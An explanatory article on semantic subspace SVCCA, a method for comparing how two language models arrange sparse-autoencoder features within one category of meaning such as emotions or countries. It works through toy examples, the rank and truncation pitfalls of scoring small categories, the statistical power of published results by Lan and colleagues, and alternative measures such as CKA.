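# Semantic subspace SVCCA: comparing language models within one category of meaning

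## Features, directions and canonical correlation

Semantic subspace SVCCA is a method for comparing two language models within a single category of meaning, such as emotions or countries. Two models may both have an internal feature that responds to joy and another that responds to grief. Researchers use the method to test whether the models also arrange those features in the same way, with joy near delight and far from grief. SVCCA stands for singular vector canonical correlation analysis, a technique that Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SVCCA* for comparing neural networks in general. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, first posted October 2024, latest revision May 2025) applied it to language-model features that belong to one category.

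This work concerns the universality hypothesis, the claim that different models converge on similar internal representations of concepts. If the hypothesis is even roughly true, tools built for one model might work on another after a suitable transformation. One such tool is the steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal state to change its behaviour.

### How activations become features

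A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer produces one vector (a list of numbers) for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in this research, has 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers.

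It would be convenient if each of the 512 numbers stood for one thing, say number 17 for joy and number 18 for grief. Mostly they don't. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), most neurons respond to inputs that have no apparent connection, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more features than that has to let their directions overlap. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, point out that this works only if each feature is rarely active, since otherwise the overlapping features interfere with one another. (Polysemantic neurons are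 weak evidence of anything learned, though: *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that a network with random weights may have them too.)

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate small network that researchers train on a model's activations to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $h$ that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

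$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h = \sum_j h_j f_j .$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $h$ is one feature, and $h_j$ is that feature's activity at the current token. The $j$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $f_j$, is the feature's direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also treats the decoder matrix as the dictionary of features, but writes the feature directions as rows, an equivalent convention.

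Training minimises the sum of two terms,

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|h\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity in $h$, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from only a few features. The SAE could also shrink the second term by making the directions longer and the activities smaller, without using fewer features, so Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every direction. Newer designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The JumpReLU type, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, replaces $\sigma$ with a function that has a threshold, so features behave almost like on-off switches.

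The number of features attributed to a model depends partly on the dictionary size chosen by whoever trains the SAE. In their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used dictionaries with twice as many features as the activation vector has dimensions. Lan and colleagues used Pythia SAEs with 32,768 features, which is 64 times the number of dimensions in Pythia-70M.

A feature therefore has both an activity and a direction. Its activity varies from token to token and shows which text the feature responds to, while its direction is a set of weights that stays the same for all text. Semantic subspace SVCCA depends on this distinction. It uses activity to select the features in a category and to match features between the two models, and then compares the directions of the matched features.

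Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that responds mostly to apostrophes, and at low activity to other punctuation. Removing it from the model's activations mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. Two other features in their dictionary also respond to apostrophes, but in contexts like "I'll" and "don't". Since a single punctuation mark can have at least three features, there is no reason to expect exactly one for joy.

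Many features match a single concept less neatly. In the same paper, a language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict the feature's activity on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features of one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The best of the five responded to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names. On average, SAE features scored well above single neurons, but the advantage shrank with depth and had nearly vanished by the final layer. "A feature for grief" is best read as shorthand for a unit that is most active on words about grief.

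### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

An analyst can't compare the direction of a grief feature in two models by taking the angle between them. A direction in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers and one in Pythia-160M has 768. Even two models of equal size learn their own axes, so the 17th number in one doesn't correspond to the 17th number in the other. The comparison has to depend only on how the features lie relative to one another within each model's space, not on how that space is oriented.

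The analyst stacks the feature directions of one model as the rows of a matrix $A$, and those of the other model as the rows of $B$. Both matrices have $n$ rows, and row $i$ of $A$ corresponds to row $i$ of $B$, but the numbers of columns may differ. The analyst then centres each matrix by subtracting each column's mean from that column.

Any weighted sum of the columns of $A$, written $Aw$, assigns one number to each feature. Geometrically it is the feature's position along some line through the model's space. A weighted sum $Bv$ does the same in the other model. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any choice of weights can produce between these two lists of $n$ numbers:

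$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v}\ \operatorname{corr}(Aw,\ Bv).$$

The next correlation, $\rho_2$, is the highest that a new pair of lists can have when each is uncorrelated with the earlier list from its own model, and so on. A value of 1 means that the $n$ features have the same relative positions along a line in one model's space as along a line in the other's. A value of 0 means that the two models share no further linear pattern.

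SVCCA puts a filter in front of this calculation. The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Centre the columns of $A$ and $B$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each, $A = U_A S_A V_A^{\top}$ and $B = U_B S_B V_B^{\top}$. The columns of $U_A$ are patterns across the $n$ features, in order of how much of the spread in $A$ each one accounts for.
3. Keep only the leading columns, $\tilde{U}_A$ and $\tilde{U}_B$. Their number is the number of retained components.
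4. Compute the canonical correlations between $\tilde{U}_A$ and $\tilde{U}_B$. Because the columns of each are perpendicular and of unit length, these are simply the singular values of $\tilde{U}_A^{\top}\tilde{U}_B$.
5. Average them. With $k$ for the smaller of the two numbers of retained components,

$$\text{SVCCA}(A,B) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i .$$

The filter is needed because canonical correlation treats all directions alike, so a direction along which the rows barely differ, perhaps only through noise, counts as much as the main one. Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary spaces. The first has 50 dimensions, the second has the same 50 plus 150 dimensions of noise, and the third has the same 50 plus 150 dimensions that carry other useful information. Comparing the first space with either of the others yields 50 correlations of 1, although the first captures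 all the useful information in the second and only part of it in the third. Removing low-variance directions beforehand distinguishes the two cases.

In an image classifier with a layer of 512 neurons, projecting the layer onto its top 25 SVCCA directions left accuracy nearly unchanged, with no retraining. The original SVCCA method keeps enough components to account for 99% of the variance. The number of components kept affects the score, and the effect can be large when there are few rows.

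### Four emotions on a rectangle

An example with four features in two dimensions is small enough to check by hand. The feature names are only for illustration. Model X has pleasant emotions to the right and unpleasant ones to the left along its horizontal axis, and intense emotions above mild ones along its vertical axis. Model Y is model X rotated by 90 degrees.

| Feature | Model X | Model Y | Model Y with two rows swapped |
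|---|---|---|---|
| elation | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| contentment | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| anguish | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| melancholy | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |

Every direction in Y is perpendicular to its partner in X, so comparing their angles directly would show no similarity. The mean canonical correlation, however, is 1. The first coordinate of X and the second coordinate of Y both give the four features the values 2, 2, −2, −2, so one canonical correlation is 1. The second coordinate of X gives 1, −1, 1, −1, and the first coordinate of Y gives the same values with the signs reversed. A weight of −1 restores the signs, so the other canonical correlation is also 1.

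Suppose the analyst mistakenly pairs X's elation with Y's contentment and X's contentment with Y's elation, as in the last column. The contrast between pleasant and unpleasant still matches in X and Y, because the two swapped features are both pleasant, but the contrast between intense and mild no longer does. For that contrast, X's values are still 1, −1, 1, −1, while Y's, after the change of sign, are now −1, 1, 1, −1, and the correlation between these lists is 0. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.5.

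Model Y has not changed. It has the same four points in the same places, and half the score is gone because of an error in the list of which row goes with which. A low score can therefore mean that two models differ or that the analyst paired their features badly, and the number alone does not tell the two apart. (With a single retained component the opposite error appears. Only the pleasant-unpleasant contrast would enter the calculation, and the score would stay at 1 despite the wrong pairing.)

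The rectangle also shows why a score needs a baseline. Of the 24 ways to pair the four features, eight give a mean of 1 and the other sixteen give 0.5, so a random pairing scores 0.67 on average. Lan and colleagues compare each of their paired scores with such a shuffled baseline, the average score of the same features under random pairings.

### What each score ignores

Lan and colleagues report a second measure next to SVCCA. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, came out of neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in 2008 for comparing sets of measurements such as neural recordings. It needs no search for matching lines. For each model the analyst draws up a table of the distances between every two features,

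$$D_{ij} = \|a_i - a_j\|_2 ,$$

where $a_i$ is row $i$ of the matrix, and then correlates the entries of one table with those of the other. The usual choice for this last step is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances from smallest to largest.

On the rectangle, RSA gives the same scores as canonical correlation for the rotated copy (1) and, as it happens, for the swapped one (0.5). The two measures differ when model X's vertical axis is stretched by a factor of four, which moves elation to (2, 4) and contentment to (2, −4). Before the stretch, elation's nearest neighbour was contentment, at a distance of 2, with anguish at 4. Now contentment is at 8 and anguish is still at 4, so anguish is the nearest. RSA between the original and the stretched rectangle is 0.5, but both canonical correlations are still 1, because multiplying a column by four does not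 change its correlation with anything.

A perfect SVCCA score means that both sets of features contain the same contrasts, but those contrasts can differ in relative size. A feature may therefore have different neighbours in the two models, which matters for the question about joy and grief.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, catalogue the transformations that leave each one unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give a similar list for the measures based on canonical correlation. For the three scores at issue here the picture is this, with RSA in its version with Euclidean distances and rank correlation:

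| Change to one of the two matrices | Canonical correlations | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the columns | same | same | same |
| Rotation or reflection | same | same | same |
| Multiplying everything by one positive number | same | same | same |
| Adding one vector to every row | same | same | same |
| Unequal stretching, or another invertible linear map | same | same only if the retained subspace stays the same | can change |
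| Reordering the rows | can change | can change | can change |

The two papers seem to disagree on whether SVCCA is sensitive to unequal stretching. Klabunde and colleagues list it as sensitive, while Kornblith and colleagues list it as insensitive under a condition. The rectangle example shows that both are right. With two retained components, the original and stretched versions score 1. With only one, that component is pleasantness in the original and intensity in the stretched version, so the score is 0.

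Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore stretching. Raghu and colleagues thought it should, because the next layer of a network can undo any invertible linear map, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues objected that scale carries information. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large components, and a measure that ignores scale gives two networks that match only in their large components the same score as two that match only in their small ones. Both arguments were about activations rather than decoder directions. The argument about the next layer does not obviously apply to decoder directions, but the objection about neighbours clearly does, which is a good reason to read the RSA score alongside the SVCCA score.

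One detail of the RSA calculation is unclear in the paper by Lan and colleagues. They name Pearson correlation as the function for comparing features within a model, but in the same sentence they say they compute the table from Euclidean distances. The choice matters because they want a measure that rotation cannot affect, and a rotation preserves Euclidean distances but can change the Pearson correlation between two rows. Their formula uses Euclidean distance, which meets this requirement.

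### From inputs in the rows to features in the rows

Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA using matrices whose rows were inputs. They described a neuron by the list of values it produces over a dataset, and a layer by the space those lists span. If two networks process the same thousand images, row 1 corresponds to the first image in both matrices, so the rows are already paired.

The original SVCCA paper also examined single categories, testing at what depth a network forms information about a particular class. The experiment used a residual network, a common design for image recognition, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It measured the similarity between each layer and the logits, the raw scores the network assigns to classes, for five classes: firetruck, two breeds of terrier, husky and eskimo dog. The similarities were computed with canonical correlation after a Fourier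 transform, a shortcut for the large layers of image networks, instead of the truncated procedure set out above. Similarity to the firetruck logit rose in earlier layers than similarity to the dog logits, and the two curves within each pair of dogs nearly coincided. The paper's code page, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), describes this as a difference between easy classes, which the network learns early, and hard ones like the husky.

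The experiment is more a demonstration than a test, because it covers only five classes in one network, and the dogs were chosen in advance because they look alike. It also differs considerably from semantic subspace SVCCA. It represents the category by an output of the network, one number per image, so the score measures how well some combination of a layer's neurons tracks that number. It doesn't compare two models or identify directions inside the layer as belonging to the class.

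Lan and colleagues transpose the decoder matrix of each SAE so that every row is a feature direction, and they compare these fixed weights instead of responses to inputs. To restrict the comparison to emotions or countries, they keep only the rows for those features. Rows that represent inputs are already paired across models, but row 1 of one SAE has no connection with row 1 of another. Many features may have no counterpart, and a wrong match distorts the result as it did in the rectangle example. To find matches, they use the activation correlation, which is the correlation between two features' activity over the same tokens, so they can only compare models that split text into tokens in the same way.

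## What the score can show when a category has few features

In a category comparison, each matrix has far fewer rows than columns. Each row is a feature pair, and the two main category tables of Lan and colleagues list between 21 and 228 pairs per category. The columns are the dimensions of the models, which number 512 and 768 for the two Pythia models and 2,048 and 2,304 for Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B. The emotion features of Pythia-70M form a matrix of 24 rows and 512 columns. If the rows were inputs, an analyst could add more by running more text or images through the network, but here they are features, and the dictionary contains only a limited number of them. With so few rows, the result depends heavily on the number of retained components.

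### Without truncation the score is always 1

For the 24 emotion features, each weighted sum $Aw$ is a list of 24 numbers. Centring makes the list sum to zero, so only 23 of the numbers can vary freely. If the analyst skips the truncation step, there are 512 weights for setting those 23 numbers. The weights can then be chosen to produce any list that sums to zero, unless some feature directions are exact combinations of others.

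The same is true of the other model, with its 768 weights. The analyst can therefore choose any list of values, such as +1 for the first twelve features in alphabetical order and −1 for the other twelve, and find a line in each model along which the features take exactly those values. The correlation between the two models' values is then 1. The same works for 22 further independent lists, so all 23 canonical correlations and their mean equal 1. They would still equal 1 if the features were paired at random or the second model's directions were replaced with random numbers.

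Kornblith and colleagues prove that any similarity index unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every full-rank matrix with at least as many columns as rows.

1. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two matrices with $n$ rows, $p$ columns and rank $n$, where $p \ge n$.
2. Add $p-n$ rows to each, chosen to cover the directions that its own rows miss. The enlarged matrices $X'$ and $Y'$ are square and invertible.
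3. Set $M = X'^{-1}Y'$. This is an invertible map, and $XM = Y$.

An index that ignores invertible maps therefore gives $X$ and $Y$ the same score against any third matrix. (Centring lowers the rank to $n-1$, so the theorem does not apply as stated, but the same proof works inside the space of lists that sum to zero.) Kornblith and colleagues had in mind image networks with more neurons in a layer than training images, and they found it odd that an index could need more examples than training did. When the rows are features, every category likewise has more columns than rows.

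### How many perfect correlations truncation leaves

Truncation is what makes SVCCA informative here, but only if it is severe. Two flat sheets that pass through the same point in a room must share at least a line, because two dimensions plus two dimensions is one more than the room has. The retained components of the two models are in the same situation. Each set of $k$ components spans a $k$-dimensional subspace of a space with only $n-1$ dimensions, so the two subspaces share at least

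$$2k-(n-1)$$

dimensions whenever that number is positive. Every shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1. With 24 features and 20 components a side, at least 17 of the 20 correlations are 1, and the score cannot fall below 0.85 even if the two models have nothing in common.

The earlier example of four emotions in a rectangle shows this effect. With four features and two components, $2k-(n-1)$ is 1, so no pairing of those features could score below 0.5.

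Below that limit there is still a good deal of overlap by chance. Klabunde and colleagues list two standard ways to condense canonical correlations into one number, the mean and the mean of the squares, and chance has a simple effect on the second. Averaged over all random pairings of the rows, the mean squared correlation is exactly

$$\frac{k}{n-1},$$

whatever the features are. (The four-feature example gives 2/3, as it should.) The plain mean is at least as large, because a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square.

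| Retained components a side | Correlations that must be 1, with 24 features | Mean squared correlation by chance, 24 features | Mean squared correlation by chance, 228 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 17 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 23 | 23 | 1 | 0.10 |

A small category therefore gets a higher score than a large one by chance alone, so raw scores for emotions and for time are not comparable. The 99% variance rule of Raghu and colleagues is also unsafe. For 24 features whose variance is spread evenly over 23 directions, the rule keeps all 23, and the score is 1 by construction. This problem is avoided only when a category's variance is concentrated in a few directions. *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) still gives the rule as its example when defining SVCCA.

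Without truncation, avoiding forced correlations would require many more features than any category has. The number of forced correlations is $k_A + k_B - (n-1)$, where $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the numbers of components on each side and $n$ is the number of features. For the Pythia pair this is $512 + 768 - (n-1)$, which reaches zero only at 1,281 features, while the largest category has 228.

### What the shuffled baselines imply about the number of components

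Lan and colleagues write that they truncate low-variance directions, but they do not state how many directions they keep. Their shuffled baselines give some indication of the number, because chance agreement depends on $k$ and $n$ in a known way.

Suppose they kept one component a side. Each model then contributes a single list of $n$ numbers, which the analyst can scale to unit length and treat as an arrow in $n-1$ dimensions. The score is the absolute value of the correlation between the two lists, or equivalently of the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For two unrelated arrows, the squared cosine averages $1/(n-1)$, since the squares of an arrow's $n-1$ coordinates add up to 1. In more than a few dimensions the cosine is close to normally distributed, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. The average absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, times its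 standard deviation. So the expected baseline is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\rho| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\,(n-1)}} .$$

With two components on each side, a similar calculation gives about $1.15/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 44% higher. The table compares both predictions with the baselines that Lan and colleagues report for layer 3 of Pythia-70M paired with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B paired with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B.

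| Models and category | Features | Printed baseline | Expected, one component | Expected, two components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, time | 228 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.08 |
| Pythia, calendar | 126 | 0.07 | 0.071 | 0.10 |
| Pythia, nature | 46 | 0.12 | 0.119 | 0.17 |
| Pythia, countries | 32 | 0.14 | 0.143 | 0.21 |
| Pythia, people and roles | 31 | 0.15 | 0.146 | 0.21 |
| Pythia, emotions | 24 | 0.15 | 0.166 | 0.24 |
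| Gemma, time | 228 | 0.06 | 0.053 | 0.08 |
| Gemma, calendar | 105 | 0.07 | 0.078 | 0.11 |
| Gemma, nature | 51 | 0.11 | 0.113 | 0.16 |
| Gemma, people and roles | 36 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.19 |
| Gemma, emotions | 35 | 0.12 | 0.137 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, countries | 21 | 0.17 | 0.178 | 0.26 |

All twelve printed values are closer to the one-component column, and the first five Pythia values match it to two decimals. This suggests that the published category scores were computed from one component on each side. This inference from the printed values can be checked against the code that Lan and colleagues released with the paper.

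Part of the inference does not assume normal distributions. Apart from sampling error, the baseline cannot be smaller than $k/(n-1)$. For the Pythia emotions, a baseline of 0.15 on 24 features means that $k$ is at most 3. This rules out the 99% rule unless nearly all of the category's variance lies in a few directions.

One of the comparisons that use all categories together, between layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, gives a further hint. Lan and colleagues report a score of 0.03, which they call an anomaly. The score rises to 0.35 when they drop the pairs in which several features share a partner. A jump that large would be unlikely in an average over hundreds of correlations but could easily occur in a single correlation, if the extra pairs changed which contrast was largest in one of the models.

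The averages for Pythia's emotions category and Gemma's people and emotions categories differ from the formula's values by about 0.015, more than sampling error would explain with 1,000 shuffles. This is probably because the formula treats the lists as random, while the shuffles reorder two fixed lists. For instance, if one or two features dominate the leading component in both models, most shuffles give a correlation near zero and the average falls below the formula's value. Only some of the p-values fit, too. Gemma's nature category, with a correlation of 0.30 on 51 features, should have a p-value of about 0.03, but the printed value is 0.01.

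The larger baselines raise a similar doubt. Lan and colleagues compared Gemma-1-2B with its instruction-tuned version and kept about half of 16,384 pairs. The formula gives 0.009, close to the 0.008 they report. For two dictionaries trained on the same small model, with 9,930 pairs, the formula gives 0.008, twice the reported 0.004. But the reported value averages only ten shuffles and has a sampling error of about 0.002.

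The baselines could also have come from a different procedure. If the code kept several components and correlated the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on, without searching for the best combinations, the expected baseline would be the same as with one component. But that would not be canonical correlation as the paper describes it, so one component is the simpler reading.

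### What one shared contrast shows

If the inference is right, a category score measures less than its name suggests. The 0.83 for emotions in Pythia would mean that each model has a line along which its 24 emotion features vary most, and that the features' positions on the two lines correlate at 0.83. The other 22 dimensions would not affect the score. If the variance were spread evenly, the leading line would account for only about 4% of it. In practice it will account for more, but how much more depends on the category, and without this share a reader cannot tell how much of the features' arrangement the score covers.

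As with the swapped rectangle, two models could match perfectly on which emotions are pleasant and differ on everything else, and a one-component score would still be 1.

The leading contrast may also be uninteresting. Lan and colleagues count which emotion words appear among the five tokens on which each of the 24 Pythia-70M features is most active. Four features respond to "free", four to "pain" and three to "smile". If features for the same word have similar directions, the line of greatest spread may mainly separate the "pain" features from the rest. Both models would show that contrast if each had a group of "pain" features, but it would not show whether joy is near delight.

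A one-component score can also be too low, as it was for the stretched rectangle. When the two largest contrasts are almost equally large, a small difference between the models can reverse their order and bring the score near 0. So a low score is only weak evidence that the models differ, even though a high score is real evidence that they share something.

### Statistical power with twenty features

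Treating the score as a single correlation makes it easy to see how much the size of a category matters for significance. Lan and colleagues report 0.39 for countries in Gemma, on 21 features. By the standard test for a correlation coefficient,

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}} = 0.39\sqrt{\frac{19}{1-0.39^2}} \approx 1.85,$$

which with 19 degrees of freedom gives p of about 0.08. Their shuffles give 0.07. The category misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and the paper singles it out as one that does not pass. On 105 features, the number in Gemma's calendar category, the same 0.39 would give $t$ of about 4.3 and p below 0.0001.

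| Features | Smallest correlation with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 21 | 0.43 |
| 24 | 0.40 |
| 51 | 0.28 |
| 105 | 0.19 |
| 228 | 0.13 |

If the true correlation were 0.39, a sample of 21 features would pass the test only about four times in ten, while a sample of 105 would pass nearly always. Gemma's score for countries is therefore no evidence that the two Gemma models arrange countries differently. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about −0.05 to 0.70. Chance could produce even the difference between Gemma's score and Pythia's, which is 0.72 on 32 features (p of about 0.10).

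These calculations wrongly treat the features as independent draws. The 24 emotion features of Pythia-70M cover only 13 different words. If features for the same word behave as one, the effective number of observations is closer to 13 than 24, and the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.55. The emotion score of 0.83 would still pass, but scores between the two thresholds would not. The shuffles used by Lan and colleagues don't correct for this, because they move each feature separately and break up groups that any fair comparison would keep together. Shuffling all of a word's features as a group would be a stricter test.

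Large categories have the opposite problem, because even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. With 228 features, a correlation of 0.13 is significant, although it accounts for less than 2% of the variance along a single line. For time words, the p-value is not very informative, so the size of the score matters more.

### Remedies and their costs

Reporting every canonical correlation is the easiest improvement. *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks*, the code page by SVCCA's inventors, describes a main script that already outputs all the coefficients and their directions. A reader of the full list could see whether two models share one contrast or ten, and could discount the correlations that the rank forces to 1. However, each comparison would no longer have a single number to put in a table. Lan and colleagues compare every layer of Pythia-70M with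 every layer of Pythia-160M in several categories, and a list for each cell would be hard to take in. Each entry would also need its own shuffled baseline, because the first canonical correlation is always the largest and looks high even for noise.

A middle course is to fix $k$ in advance, say at 5, and print it next to the score. The analyst can then subtract the part due to chance:

$$\frac{R^2 - k/(n-1)}{1 - k/(n-1)},$$

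where $R^2$ is the mean squared canonical correlation. This is 0 on average for random pairings and 1 for a perfect match, so categories of different sizes become roughly comparable. However, five components may hold most of the variance in one category and a small part of it in another. There is also no guarantee that any fixed choice works. When Kornblith and colleagues tried to match the layers of image networks trained from different random weights, they varied the truncation threshold of SVCCA and found none that recovered the layer structure.

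Projection weighting keeps all the correlations but does not count them equally. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced it because the plain mean treats every canonical direction as equally important, although networks do not rely on all the dimensions of a layer. Their score is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle| ,$$

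where $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical list in the first model, scaled to unit length, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of that model's matrix. A list that accounts for more of the original columns gets more weight. In a toy test, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of representations with a shared part and an unshared, noisy part. As the noise grew, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared part. SVCCA did somewhat better, and projection weighting remained largely stable.

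For the rectangle with two rows swapped, projection weighting gives a score of 0.67, between the full SVCCA score of 0.5 and the one-component score of 1. That seems reasonable for two models that agree about the larger of two contrasts. But weighting does not solve the rank problem, because a weighted average of ones is still 1, so an analyst with 24 features still has to truncate first. The score is also asymmetric because the weights come from only one of the models, so comparing Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M can give a different score from comparing them in the reverse order.

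Changing the aggregation in the other direction, to give the strongest correlations more weight, makes the problem worse. Huang and colleagues, who compare attention heads across a set of questions, replace the mean with a sum of $\operatorname{atanh}(\rho_i)$. This transform is infinite at 1, so they clip each correlation just below 1, which is reasonable in their setting. But in a category with more components than the rank allows, the clipping constant would determine most of the result.

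Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, leaves canonical correlation behind. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for comparing networks, as a measure that ignores rotation and overall scale but not unequal stretching. For centred matrices, its linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|B^{\top}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}} ,$$

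where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the components of the two matrices, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the squared singular values that belong to them. The second form shows how it relates to the other scores. The mean squared canonical correlation adds up the same terms $\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2$ with equal weights, and CKA weights each by the variance of the components involved. Nobody has to choose $k$.

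The evidence for CKA is strong for image networks and weaker for language. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network and checked how often each measure matched a layer with its counterpart in another copy. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, SVCCA between 9.9% and 15.1% depending on the aggregation, and projection weighting 11.1%. On Transformers trained to translate English into German, every measure did well. Linear CKA matched between 74% and 96% of the sublayers, and SVCCA between 76% and 91%, depending on where in the sublayer they took the activations and, for SVCCA, how they aggregated the correlations. Those comparisons used 75,804 tokens as rows, so rank was not a problem.

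With few rows CKA has a problem of its own. In hundreds of dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so any two sets of them have almost the same table of inner products. For two unrelated matrices of independent random numbers, CKA comes out at about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_A}{d_A+n}\cdot\frac{d_B}{d_B+n}} ,$$

with $d_A$ and $d_B$ for the numbers of columns. With the Pythia dimensions this is 0.96 for 24 features and 0.73 for 228. Real feature directions are not independent random numbers, and their baseline will be lower, but an uncorrected CKA of 0.9 on an emotion category could mean nothing at all. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) is devoted to removing this kind of bias. Corrected estimates are noisy when there are few rows, and they can turn out negative. CKA is also lenient about small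 contrasts. On the rectangle with two rows swapped it gives 0.94, because the contrast that the swap destroys has only a quarter of the variance of the one that survives.

The last remedy is to test on held-out features. The analyst finds the canonical weights from 16 of the 24 emotions, for example, applies them to the other eight, and records how well the two lists of eight positions correlate. This removes perfect correlations that come from having too many weights, since there is no reason to expect weights fitted to 16 unrelated pairs to work on eight new ones. Of the remedies, this test also best matches the practical aim of the research, because transferring a steering vector from one model to another requires a map that works for features it was not fitted on.

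Held-out testing needs more features than small categories have. A correlation on eight unrelated pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.38, so a single split is almost uninformative and the analyst has to average over many. Features for the same word have to stay on the same side of the split, or information from the fitting data leaks into the test. The fitting step needs either truncation or a penalty on large weights, known as canonical ridge. Kornblith and colleagues considered the ridge and decided against it. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation takes a lot of computation, the result depends on the sample size, and a penalty that improves the map makes it less clear what "similarity" means. The time category has 228 features, so holding out a third of them would leave 76 for testing and give a standard deviation of about 0.12, which is workable.

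## Scores for emotions, time, countries and other categories

Lan and colleagues tabulate category scores for two layer pairs, layers 3 and 5 of the two Pythia models and layers 12 and 14 of the two Gemma models. The previous section examined the baselines for these pairs. A feature belongs to a category if at least one of its top five activating tokens is on the category's keyword list, and the scores use only one-to-one matches, in which no two features share a partner. These are the results for Pythia.

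| Category | Features | SVCCA, paired | SVCCA, shuffled | p | RSA, paired | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
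| Month names | 32 | not tabulated | not tabulated | not tabulated | 0.76 | 0.00 |

A p-value of 0.00 means that fewer than five of the 1,000 shuffles reached the paired score. The average RSA score for the shuffles is 0.00 in every row. The table covers only SVCCA for Gemma.

| Category | Features | SVCCA, paired | SVCCA, shuffled | p | Paired score in Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and roles | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
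| Emotions | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Calendar | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Time | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Countries | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Nature | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Eleven of the twelve SVCCA scores pass the shuffle test, but the order of the categories is much less certain. People and roles ranks joint last in Pythia and first in Gemma, countries drops from second to fifth, and the rank correlation between the two orders is only about 0.1. If we treat each score as a single correlation, as in the earlier calculation for countries, none of the six differences between Pythia and Gemma is significant at the 5% level. So the tables don't show that models agree more about emotions than about nature.

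The calendar and time scores are not independent, because the calendar keywords are a subset of the time keywords. The Pythia pair's 126 calendar features should therefore all be among its 228 time features.

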